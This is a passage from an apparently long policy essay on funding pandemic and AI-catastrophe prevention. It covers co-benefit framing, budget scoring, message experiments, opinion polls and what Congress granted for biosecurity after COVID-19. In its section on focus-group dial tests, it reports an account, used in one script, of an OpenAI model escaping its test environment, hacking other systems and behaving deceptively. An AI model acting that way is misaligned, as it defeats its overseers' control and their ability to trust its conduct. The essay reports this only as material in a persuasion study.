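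That is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Other estimates are lower. The National Institute of Building Sciences put the saving at $6 per dollar, according to Bloomberg's *Disaster mitigation programs targeted by Trump shown to reduce future costs* (2018), and a Congressional Budget Office study of one grant programme put it at about $3. These figures suggest that the spending was worthwhile, but they are weak evidence about pandemics or AI.

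Healy and Malhotra's tests don't support the simplest version of the usual explanation, that voters are short-sighted. Voters didn't respond more strongly to money spent in the year before an election, and they gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The tests gave somewhat more support to the collective-action explanation. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared goods such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't determine whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them personally.

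In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do want disaster prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans supported spending more on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Prevention ballot measures were also as likely to pass as other measures. The authors suggest that voters simply hear less about prevention, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

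Both findings could be right. Someone may favour flood defences in a survey and still not know who paid for the local levee. In that case, co-benefits would help by giving legislators something to publicise. But an open appeal to prevent disasters might be more popular than legislators think, which would weaken the case for hiding it behind ordinary benefits. The surveys covered natural and public health disasters, which are much more familiar than extinction.

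### What the budget score leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The estimate is a single figure for how the bill would change federal spending and revenue over ten years, compared with current law (CBO, 2025). People in Washington call this figure the bill's score.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points out in its *Weekly Checkup* that a score is not a cost-benefit analysis. A score generally leaves out benefits that don't reach the federal budget. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion is the value of American lives, so none of it would count. Saving lives can make a score worse, because people who live longer may collect more in federal benefits.

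Savings from preventing rare events are also hard to count. CBO aims for the middle of the most likely outcomes, and the most likely decade has no global catastrophe, so preventing one saves nothing in its estimate. CBO can use averages when it has good records, but there are none for engineered pandemics. For a 2023 railway safety bill, by contrast, it expected about 80 spills of hazardous material a year at about $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year.

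Even well-measured savings may not count against a programme's cost in a budget estimate. In *Potential Cost Savings from the Pre-Disaster Mitigation Program*, written for CBO, Beider (2007) studied federal grants for projects such as tornado shelters and stronger public buildings. Beider estimated that the roughly $310 million spent on these grants could reduce federal disaster spending by $10–20 million a year for 50 years, enough to make them worthwhile for the federal budget alone. But CBO couldn't use savings on disaster relief to offset the cost, because future Congresses would decide how much relief to provide. It could sometimes count savings in the federal flood insurance programme, which doesn't normally depend on annual appropriations.

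The same reasoning would apply to a pandemic. Congress would probably respond with emergency appropriations, so an advocate couldn't subtract that future spending from the cost of a detection network today. If the pandemic never came, there would be no emergency spending to cite either.

Co-benefits don't solve this. If earlier warning of flu reduced what Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid to hospitals, an appropriation for sewage testing would get no credit for the savings. Under OMB's *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), which CBO and the congressional budget committees also use, scorekeepers count Medicare spending at the level current law implies unless Congress changes that law, and the appropriation doesn't change it. Many preventive measures don't save money anyway. When CBO reviewed the evidence on medical services such as vaccinations and screening,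 about 80% of those studied had raised total health spending. Disease surveillance might do better, but advocates shouldn't assume that it will.

Some legislators want CBO to look further ahead. A House bill described in congress.wiki's *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025) would let CBO report savings from preventive health care in years 11 to 30, for information only. CBO (2026) has told Congress that it sometimes provides estimates beyond ten years, as it did for anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes. Longer estimates could help with diseases that develop slowly, but they would do much less for catastrophe prevention because they still wouldn't put a value on lives or predict what a future Congress would spend.

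### Where co-benefits should help most

Since co-benefits rarely improve a score, they must work by giving legislators a reason to choose a programme over others under the same spending ceiling. They should help most when a programme needs money every year, can show visible results, and has a constituency that would miss it.

Yearly renewal matters because fear fades. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller, but a programme that relied on memories of the flood would still have found it harder to win funding each year. Supporters of a detection network could instead cite the outbreaks it found last winter.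 One moment of alarm might be enough to fund a single emergency purchase, such as a stockpile of masks.

Visible results and local supporters may help with voters too. In the late 1990s a federal scheme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in counties that took part than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. Despite the scheme's popularity, the Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The scheme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

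If the prediction is right, then of two programmes equally useful against catastrophe, the one with regular results and recipients in many districts should keep more of its money once a crisis has passed. Co-benefits should make less difference to one-time emergency money from Congress. But budget records alone can't show that the pitch made the difference, because grant recipients might have protected a programme whatever its advocates said.

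The tactic can also weaken a request, because an advocate who asks for money to reduce winter infections invites the subcommittee to compare the network with flu vaccination, extra nurses or research on antiviral drugs. If vaccination prevents more infections per dollar, the chair has a good reason to fund that instead, and the advocate has left out the argument that could have justified the network. AI safety research has the same problem if its advocates promise only more dependable software, since it then competes with ordinary computer science. The problem is less serious for small requests. Grimm's proposal for up to $100 million a year would take about 0.05% of the health subcommittee's bill, while a $10 billion network would have to provide greater everyday health benefits than many ordinary health programmes.

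## What message experiments found

Researchers and campaigners have run several experiments on which arguments about catastrophic risk persuade people. Most are about AI, and they usually compare messages about extinction with messages about present-day harms, such as lost jobs. Very few test a co-benefit. Climate researchers have studied co-benefits directly but reached different conclusions about whether mentioning them helps.

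### Extinction against everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all, and scored well if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

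The theme of a message mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth.

This method measures only relative strength, because people had to call one message the least compelling even if all four persuaded them. It also didn't test whether a message would get anyone to sign anything. Three messages per theme are a small sample of what someone could say about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Bad wording could also have lowered the score for existential risk.

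Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they think warnings about it have failed to build a movement, and they ran the message test to support that argument. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before a model's release, but they accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

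Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. It registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Its index scored each harm relative to the most mobilising one, environmental harms, which was set at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

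More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is better evidence of support than a stated intention, though signing a petition during a survey takes little effort.

Social Change Lab had sought funding for message experiments through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. These ties could raise doubts about the finding that environmental harms came top, but random assignment and a registered plan leave less room for the researchers' sympathies to affect the result.

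Jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. The two used different measures, and the American test had no environmental theme. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This could explain a middling score for jobs.

The harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act. Social Change Lab's research identified autonomous weapons as the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest. The news also affects which harms people mention. More of the trial's participants brought up child safety in their own words during the week a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked.

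Both tests found that extinction is a weak theme for recruiting the general public, but they provide much less evidence about funding. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use might sign a petition for AI regulation without wanting to pay for safety research.

### Catastrophes that people can picture

People respond better to messages about some large disasters than to messages about extinction. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, well below messages about jobs but above those about existential risk. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest age groups. A warning that AI could help someone build a weapon is close to the present-generation case.

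Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the difference. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers admit that they are extrapolating from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

If their third reason is right, pandemics could be easier to talk about than AI. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion partly because many viewers had lived through the Second World War. Most adults today have lived through COVID-19, so by the same reasoning a warning about a much worse pandemic should seem less abstract than a warning about an AI takeover. None of these experiments compared the two.

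A vivid story may also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a comparison of several stories about AI. The most compelling was an invented story, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The others came from news reports.

Citing a real incident also seemed to help in the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a research firm, held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show which lines they like.

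The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe and regulation. In the first round, it supported the warning about catastrophe by citing AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

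Engagious recommends starting with current harms and building up to catastrophe, but it reports no test of any other order, so its results can't show that the order matters. The evidence for using a real incident is better but still weak, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Engagious also didn't publish how many people took part or name a sponsor.

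One result from the first round is more relevant to co-benefit framing: participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, a way to turn the systems off in a crisis and more local say over data centres. This fits Baum's view that people can back a protective measure for their own reasons. However, the policies mostly put burdens on companies, so participants didn't have to consider which public service should lose money.

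Engagious also tested a script for the other side, with claims that AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. The claims were about AI itself, but an advocate who says that a disease-detection network will help hospitals, farms, wildlife and the economy could easily meet the same disbelief. Claiming a single, well-supported benefit might be safer.

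### Security, safety and the alternative on offer

Opinion polls have larger samples. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and oversight won every time.

| Question | Format | For oversight | Against |
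|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Choice of two | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | Choice of two | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | Choice of two | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | Choice of two | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | Choice of two | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% |
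| Formal review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% |

National-security testing drew the least support, 19 points below mandatory standards. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of the words "national security", because the two questions had different formats. The question about standards asked voters to choose between them and no regulation at all, which is unpopular, while the question about national-security testing asked about a single proposal. Among the three single proposals, national-security testing trailed general safety testing by 12 points. Even that gap could reflect the policy rather than the argument for it, since some voters may like the idea of testing but distrust security agencies.

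The national-security version also had more support among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%), while general safety testing had 72% support in both parties. An advocate who needs votes from a particular committee might care more about this party gap than about the national average.

In one question, voters' support for a local ban on data centres depended on the alternative offered. The ban won 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and protections for workers. A request for public money involves a harder comparison, and none of the eight questions mentioned a cost to taxpayers.

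The poll also suggests that mentioning catastrophe does not always put voters off. The mandatory standards in the most popular option explicitly covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control. In another question, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, but even a much lower figure would be a majority. Britons also overwhelmingly favour more active regulation, according to *UK Compass*, a report that draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults.

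These results are compatible with the low scores for extinction in the message tests, because a voter can agree that the government should prevent a disaster and still be more likely to join a campaign about schools or jobs. Broad agreement might be enough for an advocate who wants a budget item that draws little publicity, but a mass movement needs people to act.

### How people think about extinction

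Most people want governments to prevent human extinction, but they don't think about it the way longtermists do. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a study of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most saw the largest difference between the first and second outcomes, whereas longtermists usually see it between the second and third.

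The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. They found that more people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the victims were animals, when it involved less direct harm, or when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences. Shulman and Thornley cite the last of these results.

If most people are mainly upset by the deaths, an advocate who talks about the billions of people who might die loses little public sympathy by leaving out future generations. This supports the present-generation case more than it supports co-benefit framing, which leaves out those deaths as well.

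Believing that extinction would be terrible doesn't lead people to make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The accepted version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, reports that participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. They saw it as one of several important issues, and the researchers' reasoned arguments did little to change this view.

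The prompt in the 2019 study changed how bad people thought extinction would be, while the later arguments did little to change how people ranked it against other problems. These results are compatible, since someone could decide that extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still rank healthcare above it because extinction seems unlikely.

The 5% estimate is high enough for the cost-benefit case. It implies a risk of about 0.5% per decade from all causes, far more than the AI projects on Shulman and Thornley's list would need to remove to justify their cost. So a typical voter might accept the probability and still doubt that funding the projects would reduce it. If so, better evidence that the projects work would help more than a frightening description of the risk.

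In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimates that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. The AI figure is probably out of date, because AI has had much more attention since. But the results suggest that advocates of pandemic prevention could appeal to a fear many people already had, while advocates of AI safety had more explaining to do.

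A longer explanation can change some minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, assuming developers pressed ahead unimpeded. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about it beforehand tended to change their estimates more.

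The participants had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and began with a median of 50%, so they were not typical. There was also no comparison group, and some may have given the answers they thought the speakers wanted. Still, an hour of discussion is much closer than one line in a survey to the private briefings that the campaign group ControlAI has used to approach legislators.

In three preregistered experiments, Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This is evidence against some critics' worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is causing now. An advocate can therefore probably mention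 both without losing either audience, at least among the public.

### Co-benefits in climate policy

The most direct evidence on co-benefits comes from climate policy. In *Co-benefits of Addressing Climate Change Can Motivate Action Around the World* (2016), Bain and colleagues asked 6,196 people in 24 countries how acting on climate change would change society, and how willing they were to act themselves. People were more willing if they believed that climate action would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral community. These beliefs predicted willingness about as well as the belief that climate change is important.

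The pattern also held among people who weren't convinced that climate change is real, who resemble the sceptical legislators co-benefit framing is meant to reach. But the two co-benefits that stood out didn't include reduced pollution and disease, which is the climate co-benefit most like what a pandemic advocate would offer.

*Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) was much less encouraging. In two survey experiments with 1,675 people, participants were randomly assigned to read different reasons for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Some read the usual reason, the risks of climate change, while others read about new technology and green jobs, stronger communities or better health. The alternative reasons did not clearly increase support.

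The two teams' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Bain and colleagues looked at beliefs people already held. Someone who supports climate policy for other reasons may be quick to believe that it will also create jobs, so the support could have produced the belief. Bernauer and McGrath avoided this problem by assigning the messages at random. But a short passage in a survey may not convince people that a policy will create jobs, especially if they have heard the claim for years. Both results could be right if people who believe in a co-benefit are more willing to act but a few sentences aren't enough to create that belief.

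The experiment is the better guide for an advocate who plans to change only the wording of a request. It suggests that calling an AI safety grant an investment in dependable software wouldn't gain much extra public support. The survey is more encouraging for an advocate who can demonstrate the benefit. Israeli officials who had seen sewage monitoring detect polio had a much better reason to believe in it than a leaflet could have given them.

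Pandemic detection and AI safety are also less familiar than climate change. A new description might have more effect on people who haven't yet made up their minds, but they may forget it sooner, and the climate results don't show whether either is true.

If wording makes little difference, there is also less reason to leave the catastrophe out of the message. Bernauer and McGrath found no clear gain from dropping the climate argument, and an advocate who omits extinction risks seeming evasive later. The message tests on AI suggest a larger penalty for mentioning extinction, but they compared extinction messages with complaints about AI, which an advocate of safety research can't simply use instead.

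### Legislators and money

Unlike survey participants, members of Congress and their staff hear from lobbyists, have to defend their votes, and can ask an expert whether a claim is true. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

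OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes of the rise, but it is far larger than most changes in wording produce, which suggests that events may influence officials more than messages do. In the same surveys, 72% of officials favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Policies that do nothing about catastrophe were also popular, as 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country and 76% favoured retraining for workers.

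Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. An official who knows little about a subject may depend heavily on whoever explains it first, so the choice of pitch could matter more with officials than with the public. But these officials don't vote on federal spending, and most didn't expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The researchers also didn't give them different arguments to compare.

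Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on legislators, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others offered expert information. Both attracted more interest than a neutral message, and the stories did about as well as the expertise. This suggests that a treasury-style calculation has no special advantage even with legislators, though following a link in an email doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a grant.

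None of these studies measured how much funding a message produced. To test co-benefit framing properly, researchers would have to give some appropriators a pitch about winter flu and others a pitch about an engineered virus, then compare how much they granted. But only two subcommittees write the CDC's funding bill, far too few to compare in any one year. Researchers could instead run the experiment on congressional staff with a fixed, imaginary budget, so that participants would at least have to take the money from something else.

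## Biosecurity requests and what legislatures paid for

No experiment has tested co-benefit framing on appropriators, so the best evidence is what Congress did after COVID-19. By August 2021 the virus had killed more than 600,000 Americans, and legislators didn't need a forecast to believe that pandemics happen. Advocates could also promise better tests, vaccines and health services in ordinary years. This was probably when legislators were most likely to fund preparedness for its everyday benefits.

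Legislatures paid for very little of the biosecurity work requested. The table compares the main requests with what Congress granted. Several requests cover the same work, so adding them up would count some of it twice.

| Request | Sum asked | What Congress granted |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Program for Biodefense, January 2021 | About $10 billion a year | No programme on this scale |
| White House plan, September 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years, starting with $15 billion | Nothing from the bill meant to start it: House Democrats cut the preparedness money to about $3 billion, and the final law left it out |
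| President's budget for 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years | No major new money, but small increases for existing programmes |
| PREVENT Pandemics Act, 2022 | About $2 billion | Permission to spend, without the money itself |
| President's budget for 2024 | $20 billion | $65 million more for developing vaccines and treatments and $15 million more for the national stockpile |
| Industry request for 2026 | $4.4 billion for four main accounts | $3.2 billion, up from $3.1 billion |
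| Health agencies' estimate for 2027–2029 | $53.3 billion | Undecided in late November 2026 |

### The case for billions

The first of these proposals, *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), came from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge. The proposal called for the United States to treat pandemics as it had once treated the race to the moon. It listed 15 technologies to develop by 2030, including prototype vaccines, home tests, better masks and routine genetic sequencing.

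The commission called the money "an investment in our health, economy, and national security". It credited the moon programme with producing solar panels and pacemakers, and hoped for similar spin-offs in medicine, food production and space travel. It also promised jobs and an advantage over foreign competitors, and said people would no longer have to put up with seasonal flu. For readers more concerned with defence, it added that COVID-19 had put an American aircraft carrier out of action for two months.

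The commission combined co-benefit framing with direct warnings about catastrophe. It called pandemics an "existential threat" to the United States and warned that engineered diseases could be much worse than COVID-19, though it didn't argue that humanity might die out. It also asked Congress to base the budget on the size of the threat instead of past spending, which was a lot to ask because appropriators usually start from last year's figure.

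In September 2021, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) proposed many of the same technologies. Its proposed $65.3 billion budget included $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments, $5 billion for tests and $3.1 billion for early warning. Another $2 billion was for laboratory safety and preventing biological attacks.

The White House said the plan would "have major benefits for medical care and public health in ordinary times". New antiviral drugs might also treat shingles, and clinics would use the new tests for everyday infections. Vaccine factories would make other products between pandemics, perhaps including cancer vaccines, so that they would be ready for an emergency. The White House didn't think the country could leave factories idle for years and then start them up when a pandemic came.

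The White House also made an economic case. If a pandemic that costs $16 trillion strikes every 20 years, the average loss is $800 billion a year, and the plan would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of it. But that rate is probably too high. The White House's own list of outbreaks over the past century includes only three that killed more than 600,000 Americans, and one of those, HIV, did so over decades. At Shulman and Thornley's rate of one per century, the plan would have to prevent 4–6% of the loss, which still seems like a modest requirement.

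### How $15 billion became nothing

The White House hoped to get the first instalment from Build Back Better, a large bill on social programmes and climate change. Democrats planned to pass the bill by budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, the White House first proposed $30 billion for preparedness, then lowered the request in September to a $15 billion down payment on the full plan.

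KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) compares the September 2021 House bill with the November version. By November, Democrats had cut the whole bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, general public health infrastructure funding from $36 billion to $16.2 billion (55%), and pandemic preparedness funding from $15.8 billion to $3 billion (81%).

The remaining $3 billion included $1.4 billion for public health laboratories, $1.3 billion for medical supplies and manufacturing, and $300 million for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Shulman and Thornley give a total of $2.7 billion, which probably leaves out the FDA's share. The Hill reported $10 billion for the same package, probably because it also counted $7 billion for state and local health departments and the CDC.

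Advocates fought the cuts mainly with arguments about COVID-19 and everyday life. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 Stakeholder Groups Ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* describes an appeal to the Senate for at least $16 billion. The benefits the groups cited included cleaner indoor air, which they said would reduce disruptions to schools, religious services and workplaces.

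Gabe Bankman-Fried, one of the most prominent campaigners, founded the lobby group Guarding Against Pandemics. His brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it. The American Prospect described the brothers as part of a group of technology philanthropists who were interested in long-term risks, many of whom supported effective altruism. In public, Gabe Bankman-Fried argued that prevention is better than treatment and that the country had to prepare for the next pandemic. He had a well-funded lobby to promote this argument, but his approach was otherwise close to the strategy Baum recommended.

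Build Back Better never passed the Senate, and when Democrats turned it into the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, they left out the preparedness money.

### A bigger request and a cheaper law

By then President Biden had asked for much more. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) explains his $88.2 billion request, which is the biodefence programme in Shulman and Thornley's package. The request included $40 billion to develop and make vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment, $28 billion for the CDC, $12.1 billion for National Institutes of Health research and $6.5 billion for work abroad.

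This time the White House said less about ordinary benefits and more about catastrophe. It cited millions of deaths from COVID-19 and trillions of dollars in losses, and said it wanted "a world free of pandemics and other biological catastrophes". It also mentioned some everyday benefits, such as community health services and action on antibiotic resistance, but these were a minor part of the argument.

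The President asked for mandatory funding, which would have guaranteed the money for five years without annual approval. This required legislation, and after the Inflation Reduction Act the only large bill left that year was the omnibus, which combined the annual spending bills and needed some Republican votes in the Senate. Congress passed the omnibus in December without major new preparedness money, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Congress also refused a separate $10 billion request for fighting COVID-19 itself.

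The omnibus did include the PREVENT Pandemics Act, by senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. The Senate health committee had approved an earlier version by 20 votes to 2 (American Hospital Association, 2022). *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023) describes the act as the first broad reform of preparedness policy since the pandemic began. The act created a White House office for pandemics and changed the rules on disease data, laboratory safety and medical supply chains.

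The committee justified the bill mostly by citing problems during COVID-19, including shortages of masks and ventilators, late tests, exhausted health workers and worsening mental health. Almost any voter would recognise these practical complaints. They helped produce a law with support from both parties, but they didn't bring in much money.

Shulman and Thornley put the act's new spending at about $2 billion, but that overstates what Congress gave. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) noted that the sums in the March draft were authorisations, not appropriations. The White House had wanted $24.2 billion for vaccines, but the draft authorised no extra money to develop vaccines, treatments or tests, though it required a yearly report on their progress. Nikki Teran, the institute's biosecurity fellow, made the same complaint to WTSP, a Florida television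 station.

Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, welcomed the law but worried that people would think Congress had finished its work on pandemics. Advocates face this risk because a member who has voted for a new office and better planning can tell voters that they acted on pandemics, even if nobody has paid for the vaccines.

### The small increases Congress did grant

Existing programmes did better than new ones. Figures from NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, show how several of them fared in the 2023 omnibus.

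| Programme | 2022 | NACCHO's request for 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health infrastructure | $200 million | $1 billion | $350 million |
| Modernising health data | $100 million | $250 million | $175 million |
| State and local emergency preparedness | $715 million | $1 billion | $735 million |
| Medical Reserve Corps (local volunteers) | $6.24 million | $12 million | $6.24 million |

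Infrastructure and data systems, which health departments use every day, each got 75% more funding, while emergency preparedness got only 3% more. This roughly fits the co-benefits view, although the programmes that grew fastest were also smaller and newer, so the same percentage increase cost Congress less. All these increases together came to $245 million, whereas the President had asked for an average of about $17.6 billion a year.

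For 2024 the health department (HHS) asked for $20 billion in mandatory preparedness money, less than a quarter of the previous request. Congress again gave small increases to existing programmes. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop vaccines, treatments and tests, got $65 million more. Axios (2024) reported that Republicans also boasted of taking back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money, and that much of Congress had "moved on from pandemics".

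The companies that sell to the government asked for smaller sums. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, requested $1.4 billion for BARDA in its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), although the health agencies had earlier estimated the need at almost $8.9 billion. It also asked for increased funding for the national stockpile, flu preparedness and Project BioShield. BioShield buys drugs and vaccines that have almost no commercial market, such as those for anthrax and smallpox.

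The enacted figures appear in the operating plan of ASPR (2026), the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which runs these programmes.

| Account | 2025 | Industry request for 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,015 million | $1,400 million | $1,050 million |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $1,000 million | $850 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,588 million | $1,000 million |
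| Pandemic flu | $315 million | $410 million | $308 million |
| Total | $3,135 million | $4,398 million | $3,208 million |

Congress granted an increase of $73 million, about 6% of what the industry had asked for. BARDA's money includes $10 million for Disease X, a name for an illness that nobody has identified yet. People who fear an engineered pandemic worry most about an unknown disease, and the Disease X programme gets about 0.3% of the total.

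### The fight over 2027

President Trump's 2027 budget would reverse some of these increases. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* proposes $654 million for BARDA, a cut of 38%, and $725 million for BioShield, a cut of 15%. The budget would also end the Hospital Preparedness Program and the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 local units.

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the health agencies' own estimate of their needs, published in July 2026, was $53.3 billion for 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if budgets stay flat. The agencies justified the money as protection against future pandemics, drug-resistant infections and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. ASPR's interim leader, John Knox, said the funding would help the country deliver "lifesaving medical countermeasures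 when they are needed most".

The estimate reflects the agencies' professional judgement. They wanted $13.7 billion for BARDA in 2027, about ten times what the President requested for BARDA and BioShield together. The comparison includes BioShield because CIDRAP's $1.8 billion figure for BARDA's current budget seems to include it. The gap shows that an agency's own case can matter little once OMB has settled the President's figure.

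CIDRAP also quoted Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said the agencies hadn't set out a cohesive plan. A sympathetic appropriator might reasonably ask what the country would get for an extra $33 billion.

Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The House Appropriations Committee considered its health bill in June (*Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee had released its version by 18 November, seven weeks into the fiscal year, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). The Senate committee named public health and preparedness as only one of the bill's many priorities.

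The final bill will be a small test of whether co-benefits protect funding. The Medical Reserve Corps and the Hospital Preparedness Program have volunteers or hospitals in many districts, so members of Congress have local reasons to save them. BARDA's money goes mostly to companies developing products for emergencies. If local benefits matter, Congress is likely to restore funding for the first two more readily than for BARDA.

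### The World Bank's Pandemic Fund

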